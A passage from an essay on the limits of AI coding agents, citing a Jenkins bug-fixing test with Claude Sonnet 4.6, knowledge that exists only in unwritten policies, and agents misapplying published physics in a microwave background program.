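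The same may be true of knowledge about an existing system. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes a small test on 21 past bugs in Jenkins, a large program that automates software builds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 12 when it had only the bug reports and 13 when it also had a full description of the change and the names of the files. In one failure, the agent was supposed to stop users from deleting a build that was still running. It blocked deletion from the command line but not by other routes, because it had not changed the function they all used. The article recommends keeping better records of how a system works but didn't test whether they would have helped.

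Some knowledge isn't in any document an agent could find. Zietsman gives the example of a rule in an unpublished internal policy. Similarly, a model can't look up the shop owner's wish to exclude tax if the owner never wrote it down. In both cases a person has to supply the fact, though the shop owner needs no special training to do so.

The errors in the microwave background program were different, because the relevant physics was in published papers, some of which the agent had read. The case for a human specialist there depends on the agents' failure to apply what they had read, and newer models may do better. Researchers could test this by giving current models the faulty versions of the program and the same papers, without hints, and counting how many of the errors they flag.
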